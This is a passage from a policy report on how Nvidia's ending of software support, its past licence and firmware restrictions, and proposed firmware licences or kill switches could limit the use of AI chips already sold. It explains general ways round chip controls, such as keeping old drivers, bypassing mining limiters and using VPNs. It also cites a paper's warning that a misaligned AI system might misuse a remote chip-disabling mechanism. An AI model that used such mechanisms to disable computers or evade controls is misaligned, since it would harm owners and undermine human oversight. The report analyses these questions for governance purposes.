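An owner can keep using the last versions of the driver, toolkit and serving engine that support the card. Existing models then run as before, and it may be months or years before the owner wants to run a new model that the old software can't load.

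Security flaws accumulate faster. On 1 October 2026, WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026) reported an Nvidia update that fixed 114 flaws, 98 of them in the graphics driver and 16 in the software that shares a GPU among virtual machines. Nvidia rated 76 as high severity and one as critical. The update covered several driver branches, so some of the flaws may not affect Maxwell, Pascal or Volta cards, but an owner who had stopped updating the driver a month earlier would have missed every fix that applied to their card. Nvidia will stop issuing fixes for the V100 in 2028, leaving every owner exposed to flaws found after that.

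The operating system is the last part of the software to cause problems. Once the owner stops upgrading the Linux kernel so that the old driver keeps working, the kernel's flaws also go unfixed. New hardware may need a newer kernel, which makes it harder to replace a failed network card or the whole server.

The effect of all this depends on who owns the GPU.

A hobbyist with one or two cards can put up with most of the effects of lost support. The machine is at home, usually with a single trusted user. When a new model won't load, the owner can try llama.cpp or a community fork, and do without the model if neither works.

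**A university cluster** is in a harder position because its users need different software. One group may need the newest PyTorch while another needs an old version to repeat an experiment. The administrators can't leave security holes open on a machine with hundreds of accounts, and they seldom have anyone who can write GPU kernels. Suppose the cluster has 64 A100s bought for $10,000 each. Hiring an engineer for $150,000 a year to keep them working would cost almost a quarter of their total purchase price every year. The university would probably do better to spend that money on new GPUs.

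**A well-funded laboratory** can spread the cost of the same work over many more chips. Ten kernel engineers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is only 2% of what the laboratory would have paid for 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each ($250 million). The cost of the work hardly rises with the number of chips, because a kernel that works on one H100 works on all of them. Coding agents could reduce it further.

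Such a laboratory also depends less on other people's software. A company that trains its own models chooses their design and can avoid operations that run badly on its chips. DeepSeek, for example, wrote its own attention kernels, FlashMLA, for Hopper GPUs. The laboratory can isolate its cluster from the internet, and it can repair more of the driver than a V100 owner can, because Nvidia's open kernel modules support the A100 and H100 but not the V100. It would still need Nvidia to fix faults in the firmware and the closed parts of the driver.

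A laboratory with a frozen toolkit would lose some speed if programmers elsewhere kept finding better ways to use the chip. FlashAttention-3, for example, sped up the H100 a lot two years after the card came out. Gains of that size are less likely eight years after release, when developers know the hardware well. The laboratory's own engineers could also copy any published method.

### The weakest chips lose support first

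Ordinary deprecation reaches the weakest chips before the most powerful ones, which is the wrong order for limiting dangerous uses of AI. The first US export controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered the A100 and H100 but not the V100. Nvidia has so far removed toolkit support only from GPUs that the US government did not consider powerful enough to control.

Lost support also comes too late to affect the training of the most capable models. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a leading chip to train such models a median of 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For the V100, that was around 2021, four years before CUDA 13. By the same measure, the A100 reached this point around 2024, and the H100 is reaching it now, at least four years before it is likely to lose support.

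The next table estimates how much of the world's AI computing power Ampere and Hopper would account for at the early end of their ranges. It starts from 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumes that every old chip still works. It includes a slower growth rate in case the present boom ends.

| Generation | H100 equivalents | Removal | Share if capacity grows 2.6 times a year | Share if it grows 1.5 times a year |
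|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 0.7 million | End of 2028 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Hopper | 4.3 million | End of 2030 | 0.2% | 3.8% |

Either way, the chips would hold at most a few percent of total computing power, but that can still be a large amount. The 4.3 million H100s are enough for about 260 clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Old chips will matter less each year if the main danger comes from the most capable models of the day. But if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, an H100 will be at least as dangerous in 2033 as it is now, and better algorithms may let its owner reach that ability with fewer chips.

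GPUs can lose some software support before Nvidia removes them from its toolkit. The A100 already can't run vLLM's sparse latent attention, six years after the GPU's release and perhaps four years before Nvidia drops it. This affects people who rely on vLLM to run the newest open-weight models. A laboratory with its own kernel engineers could write an A100 version if it would run fast enough to justify the work.

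## Have vendors used software to restrict chips they had already sold?

Nvidia has used software or licence terms several times to limit what buyers could do with its GPUs, but it has seldom removed features from cards people already owned. The clearest exception is in Russia, where in 2022 it stopped renewing licences that let several users share one GPU. Its best-known restriction, a limit on cryptocurrency mining, applied only to new cards, and outsiders overcame it after about 14 months.

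Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are a poor buy because it supports only authorised products. However, people in China have kept buying and using them, and independent workshops there repair them for a small fraction of what the chips cost.

| Restriction | Means | Did it affect cards already sold? | How long it held | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limit, 2021 | Signed driver and firmware | No | About 14 months | Miners who bought new cards |
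| Ban on GeForce cards in data centres, 2017 | Driver licence | Yes, with newer drivers | Still in the licence, often ignored | Hosting companies and research institutes |
| Clause against translating CUDA programs, 2021 | Toolkit licence | Not on Nvidia cards | No known enforcement | Potentially, buyers of rival chips |
| End of Grid licences in Russia, 2022 | Licences that expire | Yes | No known reversal | Game-streaming companies and players |
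| No support for smuggled chips | No repairs, replacements or help | Yes | The chips remain in use | Chinese owners |

### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many GPUs that gamers struggled to find one. Miners of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on GPUs, had to repeat a calculation called hashing as often as possible. Nvidia announced that drivers for its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). It launched a separate line of mining cards at the same time so it could still sell to miners.

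The limit depended on more than the driver. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware.

Nvidia did not apply its mining limit to cards it had already sold. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, the company confirmed that other cards would keep their full mining speed even with the new driver. The magazine thought that slowing them down after purchase would have been unfair to people who had bought them for mining, and possibly a legal risk. When Nvidia extended the limit to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti in May 2021, Wuebbling again promised, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that it would affect only newly made cards. Those cards carried a "Lite Hash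 Rate" label, so buyers could tell that their mining speed was limited.

Exempting existing cards also made practical sense, because RTX 3080 owners already had drivers without the limit and could have kept using them. RTX 3060 owners had no such driver, because Nvidia had included the limit from the start.

In March 2021, Nvidia mistakenly released a developer driver for the RTX 3060 without the complete limit on Ethereum mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia took it off its site, but the copies people had already downloaded had no expiry date and kept working. The driver was for Windows, which limited the damage because large mining companies preferred Linux. Nvidia later restored the limit in another driver, as Laptop Mag's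 *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, but users could avoid it by staying on the March version.

The limit failed in May 2022. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that NiceHash, a mining-software company, could fully unlock some of the cards. By 19 May, outsiders had partly or fully overcome all three versions of the limit, according to Harmer's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (2022). TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reported that an earlier tool promising the same thing had turned out to be malware.

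Miners had good reason to keep trying. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day. If the limit cost its owner half of that, a company with 10,000 such cards would have lost about $9 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of programming. Fourteen months may still have been long enough to be useful to Nvidia, because Ethereum ended mining altogether in September 2022.

### A ban on gaming cards in data centres

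At the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers to prohibit their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said these cards were not designed to run around the clock in crowded racks, but Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* noted that many people saw the change as a way to sell its more expensive cards.

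The price gap makes that suspicion plausible. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) listed a GTX 1080 Ti at $699 and a V100 at over $9,000, so one V100 cost as much as about 13 GTX 1080 Tis. Even together, the 13 cards would have been slower than the V100 at 64-bit calculations, but AI models seldom need that precision.

The ban could affect cards already sold, but only through new drivers. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of the computer company Lambda, dated the change to 30 November 2017 and concluded that drivers released earlier were still fine to use. A company already running GTX 1080 Tis in a data center could therefore continue under the old terms by keeping its old driver. But new AI software eventually needs a newer driver, so the company would have had to accept the new terms or stop upgrading its software.

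No code in the driver enforces the ban, and a GeForce card works the same in a data centre as it does at home. Nvidia told The Register that it would discuss unlicensed uses with customers case by case, and that it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial research below data-centre scale. That left universities unsure whether their use was allowed. A technician at an academic medical research facility complained to The Register that the clause exposed researchers to legal threats for using cards that were good enough for their work.

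Some companies complied quickly. According to TechPowerUp, the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet suspended new GeForce servers in December 2017. Others ignored the ban or reached an arrangement with Nvidia. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a start-up asked how a competitor could openly rent out GeForce cards while belonging to Nvidia's programme for start-ups. The reply confirmed that using these cards in a data centre breaks the licence, but did not explain why the competitor could do it.

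The practice is now common. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* found several cloud platforms offering that card, though one of them relies partly on consumers' own computers, not data centres. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* advertises the same card by the hour. At that rate, a $3,000 card earns back its purchase price in about 90 days of continuous use, before electricity and other costs.

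Nvidia has since tightened the terms. Its February 2025 driver licence still bans data-centre use, no longer makes an exception for blockchain, and forbids commercial hosting with the software unless the licence expressly allows it.

### The CUDA clause and ZLUDA

Nvidia has also used a licence to discourage people from running CUDA programs on other companies' chips. ZLUDA, an open-source program, translates software written for CUDA so that it can run on other GPUs, such as AMD's. The CUDA licence prohibits users from reverse-engineering the toolkit's output to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform".

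The clause attracted attention in March 2024, when a software engineer noticed it in the files that come with the toolkit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found it in the files for CUDA 11.6 and later but not in those for 11.4 or 11.5, and named ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers as the apparent targets. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms* traced the rule back to the 2021 online licence.

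ZLUDA's biggest setback came from AMD rather than Nvidia. In August 2024, at AMD's request, the developer removed the code written while AMD was funding the project, then began rebuilding from an older version. The Nvidia clause may have made companies more reluctant to fund or use such tools, but that effect is hard to measure.

The clause does not stop anyone from adapting CUDA programs for an older Nvidia card, because a V100 is still an Nvidia platform. The driver licence is more of a problem for owners of old cards, because it forbids them to reverse-engineer or modify the parts that Nvidia supplies only as machine code. They therefore may not repair a security hole in those parts, even if they know how.

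### What Russian customers lost after 2022

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the latest tech titan to suspend its Russia business* reported that the halt covered all its products. Nvidia also stopped selling and renewing licences for Grid, its software for sharing a GPU among several virtual machines. Tech Beastz's *Sberbank and Yandex may start having problems.Nvidia's reason* (2022) dates this to June 2022. Unlike the sales halt, the end of licensing could affect cards already in the country.

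This immediately affected game-streaming companies. Andreikovets, citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies* that the same server with two Nvidia cards could now serve only two players at a time instead of eight. A company therefore needed four times as many servers for the same number of customers, and prices began to rise.

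Kommersant also expected trouble for the supercomputers of the bank Sberbank, the internet company Yandex and the phone operator MTS. The effect on AI work there was probably smaller, because a large training job uses whole GPUs, often hundreds of them, and has little need for software that divides one card among several users.

Ordinary drivers seem to have remained available in Russia. Nvidia's *Download Drivers* (2022) offered a Russian-language security update for GeForce cards in December 2022. That alone proves little, since many people outside Russia speak Russian. But users in Russia evidently expected to get drivers, because they complained when downloads failed in October 2024. Volokita's *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (2024) reported that Nvidia's website was refusing requests from Russia and Belarus, though users could get round this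 with a VPN, which hides their location. The downloads worked again a day later. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributed the failure to a technical error, but Nvidia did not comment.

Intel went further than Nvidia by blocking driver and software downloads in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. It later partly reversed course, reportedly restoring the downloads by January 2023 (Alcorn, 2023, *Russia*). Russian media also reported that Microsoft had resumed automatic updates for Windows 11.

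### Are smuggled chips a "losing proposition"?

US export rules have barred the sale of the A100 and H100 to China since 2022. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had recently entered the country. Nvidia replied that data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. It called building them from smuggled chips a losing proposition "both technically and economically" (quoted in Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'*, 2025).

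The argument suits Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China legally and has little interest in stricter rules, but it is partly true. US law prevents Nvidia from repairing or replacing restricted chips in China, whereas owners elsewhere can usually get a faulty GPU replaced under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Under the terms of Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support*, paid help from its engineers also ends when a product changes owners.

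Chinese workshops have taken over much of the physical repair work. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reported that about a dozen companies repair advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s. They replace fans and broken parts, repair circuit boards, diagnose memory faults and test software. One company, founded by people who had fixed gaming cards for 15 years, handled up to 500 AI chips a month and could test them in a room with space for 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and a smaller company charged about 10% of the original selling price.

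These repair prices are low compared with the price of the chips. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives a black-market price of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If a chip bought for $45,000 needed a $2,800 repair every two years, repairs would average $1,400 a year, or about 3% of the purchase price.

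The mark-up on smuggled chips is a much larger expense. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even at 1.5 times, the company in this example would have paid $15 million extra for its chips, as much as it would spend on repairs in ten years. So the ban on sales makes a smuggled data centre expensive, and the lack of official repairs adds only a little. (The estimate leaves out lost working time and chips that nobody can fix.)

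The workshops may not be able to repair every chip that fails. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 169,000 chips into China in 2024. If each chip needs a repair every two to five years, those chips alone would need 34,000 to 85,000 repairs a year. The two companies that BNN Bloomberg describes could do at most 8,400 a year, and a dozen companies the size of the larger one could do 72,000. Many of the chips were still new in 2025, but as they age, owners could face repair delays unless more workshops open.

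Many buyers have judged smuggled chips worth the money, and the number in use is the strongest evidence against Nvidia's claim. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a larger national total of 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including foreign cloud services, which would reduce the smuggled share to about a quarter.

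Buyers of restricted chips include institutions that would normally value official support. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $30,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 on smuggled Blackwell GPUs. Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*, describes similar allegations about DeepSeek as unverified.

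In July 2026, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that diverted products would get "no service, support, or updates". Updates are the hardest of these to withhold. Nvidia offers its drivers and the CUDA Toolkit for public download, and one person with a copy can pass it on to a whole data centre. PyTorch and vLLM are open source. To keep updates from smuggled chips, Nvidia would need software that checks whether each chip is authorised, and it did not mention one in its statement.

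### Why some restrictions lasted longer than others

A licence term mainly deters users who have something to lose by breaking it. Sakura Internet may want to buy more GPUs from Nvidia, so it has a strong reason to avoid a dispute, unlike a company that buys through smugglers. The driver licence requires users to obey US export rules and ends automatically if they break its terms, so many owners of smuggled chips probably have no valid licence, but their GPUs still run.

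Signed code restricts everyone who owns the card, including people who have never read the licence. The mining limit lasted more than a year although thousands of miners wanted to remove it, which no licence clause could have achieved. But the restriction works only if the signed code has no mistakes. Nvidia had signed the faulty driver of March 2021, so the driver was valid, and it stayed valid because it had no expiry date.

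Restricting a card after its sale is harder, because the owner can usually keep using software from before the restriction. The Grid licences were different because customers had to renew them from the start. Nvidia only had to refuse the next renewal, and did not need to change anything on the Russian servers or persuade anyone to install an update.

AI software falls between these two cases. An H100 owner can keep using a saved driver but needs updates to support new models and fix security flaws. Withholding updates would therefore take effect slowly, and it would fail if owners could still download them, as Russian users did through a VPN in 2024.

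Restrictions also differ in how much work it takes to get round them. Once NiceHash had a working program, it could distribute copies to every miner with a suitable card at almost no extra cost. A workshop in Shenzhen has to repair each broken H100 separately, with skilled workers and spare parts. Refusing repairs is therefore a weak restriction on any one owner, but outsiders cannot get round it for all owners at once.

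## Could software support be withheld deliberately as a governance measure?

A government could have Nvidia withhold software from particular GPUs or owners, but GPUs already in use would keep working with the software they have. To shut one down, Nvidia would need to release signed firmware that checks for a licence, and the owner would need to install it. Owners whom the government wants to stop would have little reason to install it.

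### Four ways to withhold support

| Policy | What Nvidia would do | Effect on a GPU already sold | Owners affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deprecation | Drop each generation at the usual time | No new software after about eight to 11 years | All |
| Early end of support | Drop chosen GPUs sooner in order to limit their use | No new software from an earlier date | All |
| Conditional updates | Supply updates only for registered GPUs or approved places | No new software unless it meets the condition | Those who fail the condition and can't find a copy |
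| Renewable licence | Release firmware that stops the GPU when its licence runs out | None until the owner installs the firmware | Those who can't get a licence |

Suppose a company in China owns 10,000 smuggled H100s and has saved a complete set of software from December 2026. Ordinary deprecation would not affect it until about 2030 to 2033, when Nvidia is likely to drop Hopper from the toolkit.

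If Nvidia ended software support for Hopper early, in 2028, a company with smuggled Hopper GPUs would lose two to five years of new toolkits, but so would every lawful owner. Nvidia had sold four million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of that year. Even if all of it came from those four million GPUs, the policy would affect about five lawfully owned GPUs for each smuggled one.

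Conditional updates would be better targeted, but their effectiveness depends heavily on where Nvidia puts the check. If Nvidia checks customers on its download page, someone abroad with one registered GPU can download the driver and send it to the company. Nvidia could instead put the check in the driver, which would request an identity signed with a key inside each GPU when the machine starts, a procedure called attestation, and stop if the GPU isn't on an approved list. A copied file would then be useless on its own. A skilled programmer might remove the check from the part of the driver that runs on the host computer, but could not change the firmware without Nvidia's signing key. Neither check would affect the driver that the company saved in 2026.

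A licence check in firmware has the same weakness. An H100's driver loads much of the GPU's firmware each time the machine starts, so an old driver loads old firmware. Nvidia's signature on that firmware is still valid, and the GPU will reject it only after recording that old versions are no longer allowed. The company can avoid installing anything that makes this change, and Nvidia can't push an update to a cluster with no internet connection.

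### How a renewable licence would work

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a licence check that Nvidia or another vendor could add to existing chips. Each licence is a small file that names one GPU, carries its own serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file. The GPU then goes through these steps:

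1. At start-up, it looks for a licence that it has not used before.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the GPU's identity and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any earlier licence.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down the allowance as it works. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

If it finds no valid licence, it refuses to compute.

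Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles per second, an H100 would use these up in about 6.4 days. The owner of 10,000 H100s would need roughly 570,000 licences a year, which software could request and install automatically.

The GPU must keep a record of which licences it has used, or the owner could reuse the same one indefinitely. Petrie suggests recording them in spare fuses, tiny links that a chip can blow but not restore, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, the example licences would run out in less than two years. To last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and a regulator who wanted to stop the GPU might have to wait that long. The GPU could instead request new permission at every start-up, which saves fuses but makes the system more complicated.

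Permanent memory also holds the oldest firmware version that the GPU will accept. Once the owner has raised this minimum, the GPU can no longer go back to unlicensed firmware. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes signature checks and protection against old firmware, so Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has the necessary features. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a vendor could release licensing firmware for new and existing chips within a year.

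Getting owners to install the firmware would be harder. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition for keeping a warranty or for easier approval of future purchases. These incentives could work on a cloud company that buys new GPUs every year, but not on the owner of smuggled H100s, who has no warranty and no lawful supplier. The licence would be more useful against later smuggling. If a lawful owner had installed the firmware, a GPU that then disappeared from the data centre would stop working within days or weeks.

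An attacker might defeat the licence by tampering with the chip itself, though Petrie expects this to require expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. A later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), accepts that firmware versions could have a single weak point. It would place thousands of security blocks in each chip, each checking separately for permission. This should be much harder to defeat, but nobody can add the blocks to existing GPUs.

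### The case for withholding software

A supporter could argue as follows:

1. The owners whom a government wants to limit need new software.
2. Nvidia controls that software.
3. Those owners can't copy it or write a replacement.
4. Withholding it would affect them more than it affects other owners.

If all four premises hold for the same owners and the same software, a government could limit dangerous uses of GPUs already sold without doing much harm to anyone else.

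### Do these owners need new software?

People who run other developers' open-weight models need new software fairly often, because a new model may use a kind of attention that an old serving engine can't compute. A laboratory that trains its own models needs new software much less, because it can choose designs that suit the software it already has.

Withholding security fixes would not stop a self-sufficient laboratory from training models if it isolated its cluster, because an unpatched H100 trains a model as fast as a patched one.

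Better algorithms can also make up for old software. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation RAND, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after its first demonstration, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. An owner whose toolkit no longer gets updates can still use many of the new algorithms, because a better training method often needs only ordinary operations that old versions of PyTorch have.

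Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 H100s to develop today, and better methods halve that number every year. In three years, 1,250 H100s would be enough. If old software made them 20% slower, the developer would need about 1,560, or would have to wait about four more months for better methods. These numbers are invented, but they show why a modest loss of speed may delay a developer only briefly.

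A licence would avoid this problem once the firmware was in place, because the owner would need regular permission to use the GPU at all, however good the saved software was.

### Does Nvidia control what they need?

Nvidia firmly controls its driver and the signed firmware that even open-source drivers need. It also controls the CUDA Toolkit, though programmers can partly avoid the toolkit by using LLVM or Vulkan. Nvidia does not control PyTorch, vLLM or llama.cpp, whose developers add most of the support for new models.

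A supporter could answer that these projects depend on Nvidia's software, so an owner who can't get new drivers will eventually lose access to new prebuilt packages (wheels) too. But the source code will still be available, and H100 owners could compile it with CUDA 13 after Nvidia had moved to later versions, much as V100 owners now use CUDA 12.

Nvidia therefore has the most control over the software that owners can go longest without updating. A laboratory may want a new serving engine every month, but it can run the same driver for years.

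### Can they copy or replace it?

Copying the software is easy unless each GPU's identity has to be verified. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses cryptography to verify GPUs. Owners outside such a system would have only the software versions they had saved and whatever they could write themselves.

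If one or two volunteers can maintain a fork for the V100, Chinese H100 owners could do much more, since they have more money and could share the work. A team of kernel engineers with a budget of $5 million a year would cost less than $8 a year for each H100's worth of smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's estimate.

A company with 10,000 H100s could afford its own software team, even if competing companies would not share their code. Withholding software support would slow the company at first, but would be unlikely to make the GPUs a bad investment.

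### Who would be affected most?

Ending support early would be a poor way to limit the most capable users. It would harm universities more than large laboratories, which can spread the cost of maintenance over many more GPUs.

Conditions and licences could spare lawful owners from losing support, but only if Nvidia or a regulator could identify them. A GPU's location is only a rough guide to who owns it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show which of two companies in Kuala Lumpur has a GPU.

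One way to check a GPU's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 km and back in a millisecond, so a delay of a third of a millisecond shifts the estimate by about 30 km. An owner can make a GPU seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make the answer travel faster than light.

Knowing a GPU's location is also not enough to identify who is renting it. The US government addressed this with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, an overseas data centre needs a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 on the scale in existing US chip rules. If the new rule uses the same scale,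 the threshold is about 760 H100s.

A register of owners would solve some of these problems but complicate second-hand sales. Suppose a university buys 64 used A100s from a broker who has lost the original paperwork. Nvidia could refuse to register the chips, which would punish a lawful buyer, or accept a simple statement from the broker, which smugglers could also write.

### What the main proposals would cover

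The main proposals for controlling AI chips do not depend on ending software support early. Most would add a licence or a location check to chips that companies have not yet sold.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), one of the best-known proposals, comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It recommends a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date, and could also require a current licence. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, owners would have to install the corrected version to keep using their chips, so the vendor would be forcing updates on owners rather than withholding them.

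CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. It suggested that in the meantime they could put an early version of the licence in the firmware of chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. It also proposed rewarding companies that develop these features with easier access to export markets.

RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, discusses two ways to limit the use of advanced chips designed in the US. One is the kind of licence that Petrie later developed for firmware. The other would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of chips, which would stop owners from combining many small purchases into one large cluster. The report is mainly about the terms of future sales, since its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research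 on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, links these ideas to export policy, and its subtitle refers to exempting chips from existing controls.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a modified chip with a signed certificate that a regulator would renew periodically. If the certificate expired, the chip would stop or slow down. The regulator could change the rules through firmware updates. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might use such a mechanism to disable computers, and they think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

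Other researchers focus more on existing chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that some controls may need only new firmware or drivers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that deactivates a chip or limits its functions when it moves to an unauthorised area. The stated aim is only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and the firmware would be used alongside ordinary export controls.

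The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, concerns the location of chips. The version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require "chip security mechanisms" on controlled chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the bill: inspections, statements from companies and signals from the GPU. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible.

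On 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The day before, Senator Tim Scott had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). House and Senate leaders had already accepted the plan. Politico called Scott's support a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

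The two companion bills also do not restrict software for existing GPUs. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing, but of the machines that make chips. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, which makes these machines, would need US permission to service restricted ones in China.

| Proposal | GPUs already sold | Role of software |
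|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Possibly some exported GPUs | Owners must keep firmware up to date |
| RAND | Mainly future exports | Not the main method |
| Petrie | Yes, if owners install the firmware | Firmware contains the licence check |
| Sastry and colleagues | Mainly modified new chips | Updates can change the rules |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Possibly, if owners install the firmware | Firmware limits chips in unauthorised areas |
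| Chip Security Act | Not in the version introduced in 2025 | Software may report location |

### Nvidia's position on kill switches

In an August 2025 statement, Nvidia rejected any means of disabling its GPUs remotely. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, wrote the statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). China's cyber regulator had just questioned Nvidia about the H20, a weaker Hopper GPU made for the Chinese market.

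Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) argues that hackers could take over a control meant for a government. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts software for monitoring and updates if the customer knows about it and consents.

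Part of this argument does not apply to an openly announced licence. In Petrie's design, the owner knows that the check exists, and the regulator never connects to the GPU. But the licence would still depend on the regulator's signing key, and anyone who stole that key could issue licences to anyone. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two out of three, so that one stolen key would not be enough. One regulator's system could also fail without stopping any GPUs.

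Nvidia's objection is even weaker against ending updates early, which requires no switch in the chip. The company already ends updates for every generation eventually.

Nvidia has since become more willing to track its products. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the new tracking service had no kill switch. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

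This comes close to conditional support, except that the reward is future sales and partner status. Neoclouds have a good reason to comply because they want new GPUs. An executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval. Nvidia says that customers use Fleet Intelligence to monitor more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were Hoppers, that would be only about 2.5% of the four million Hoppers Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025.

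### US law on software and servicing

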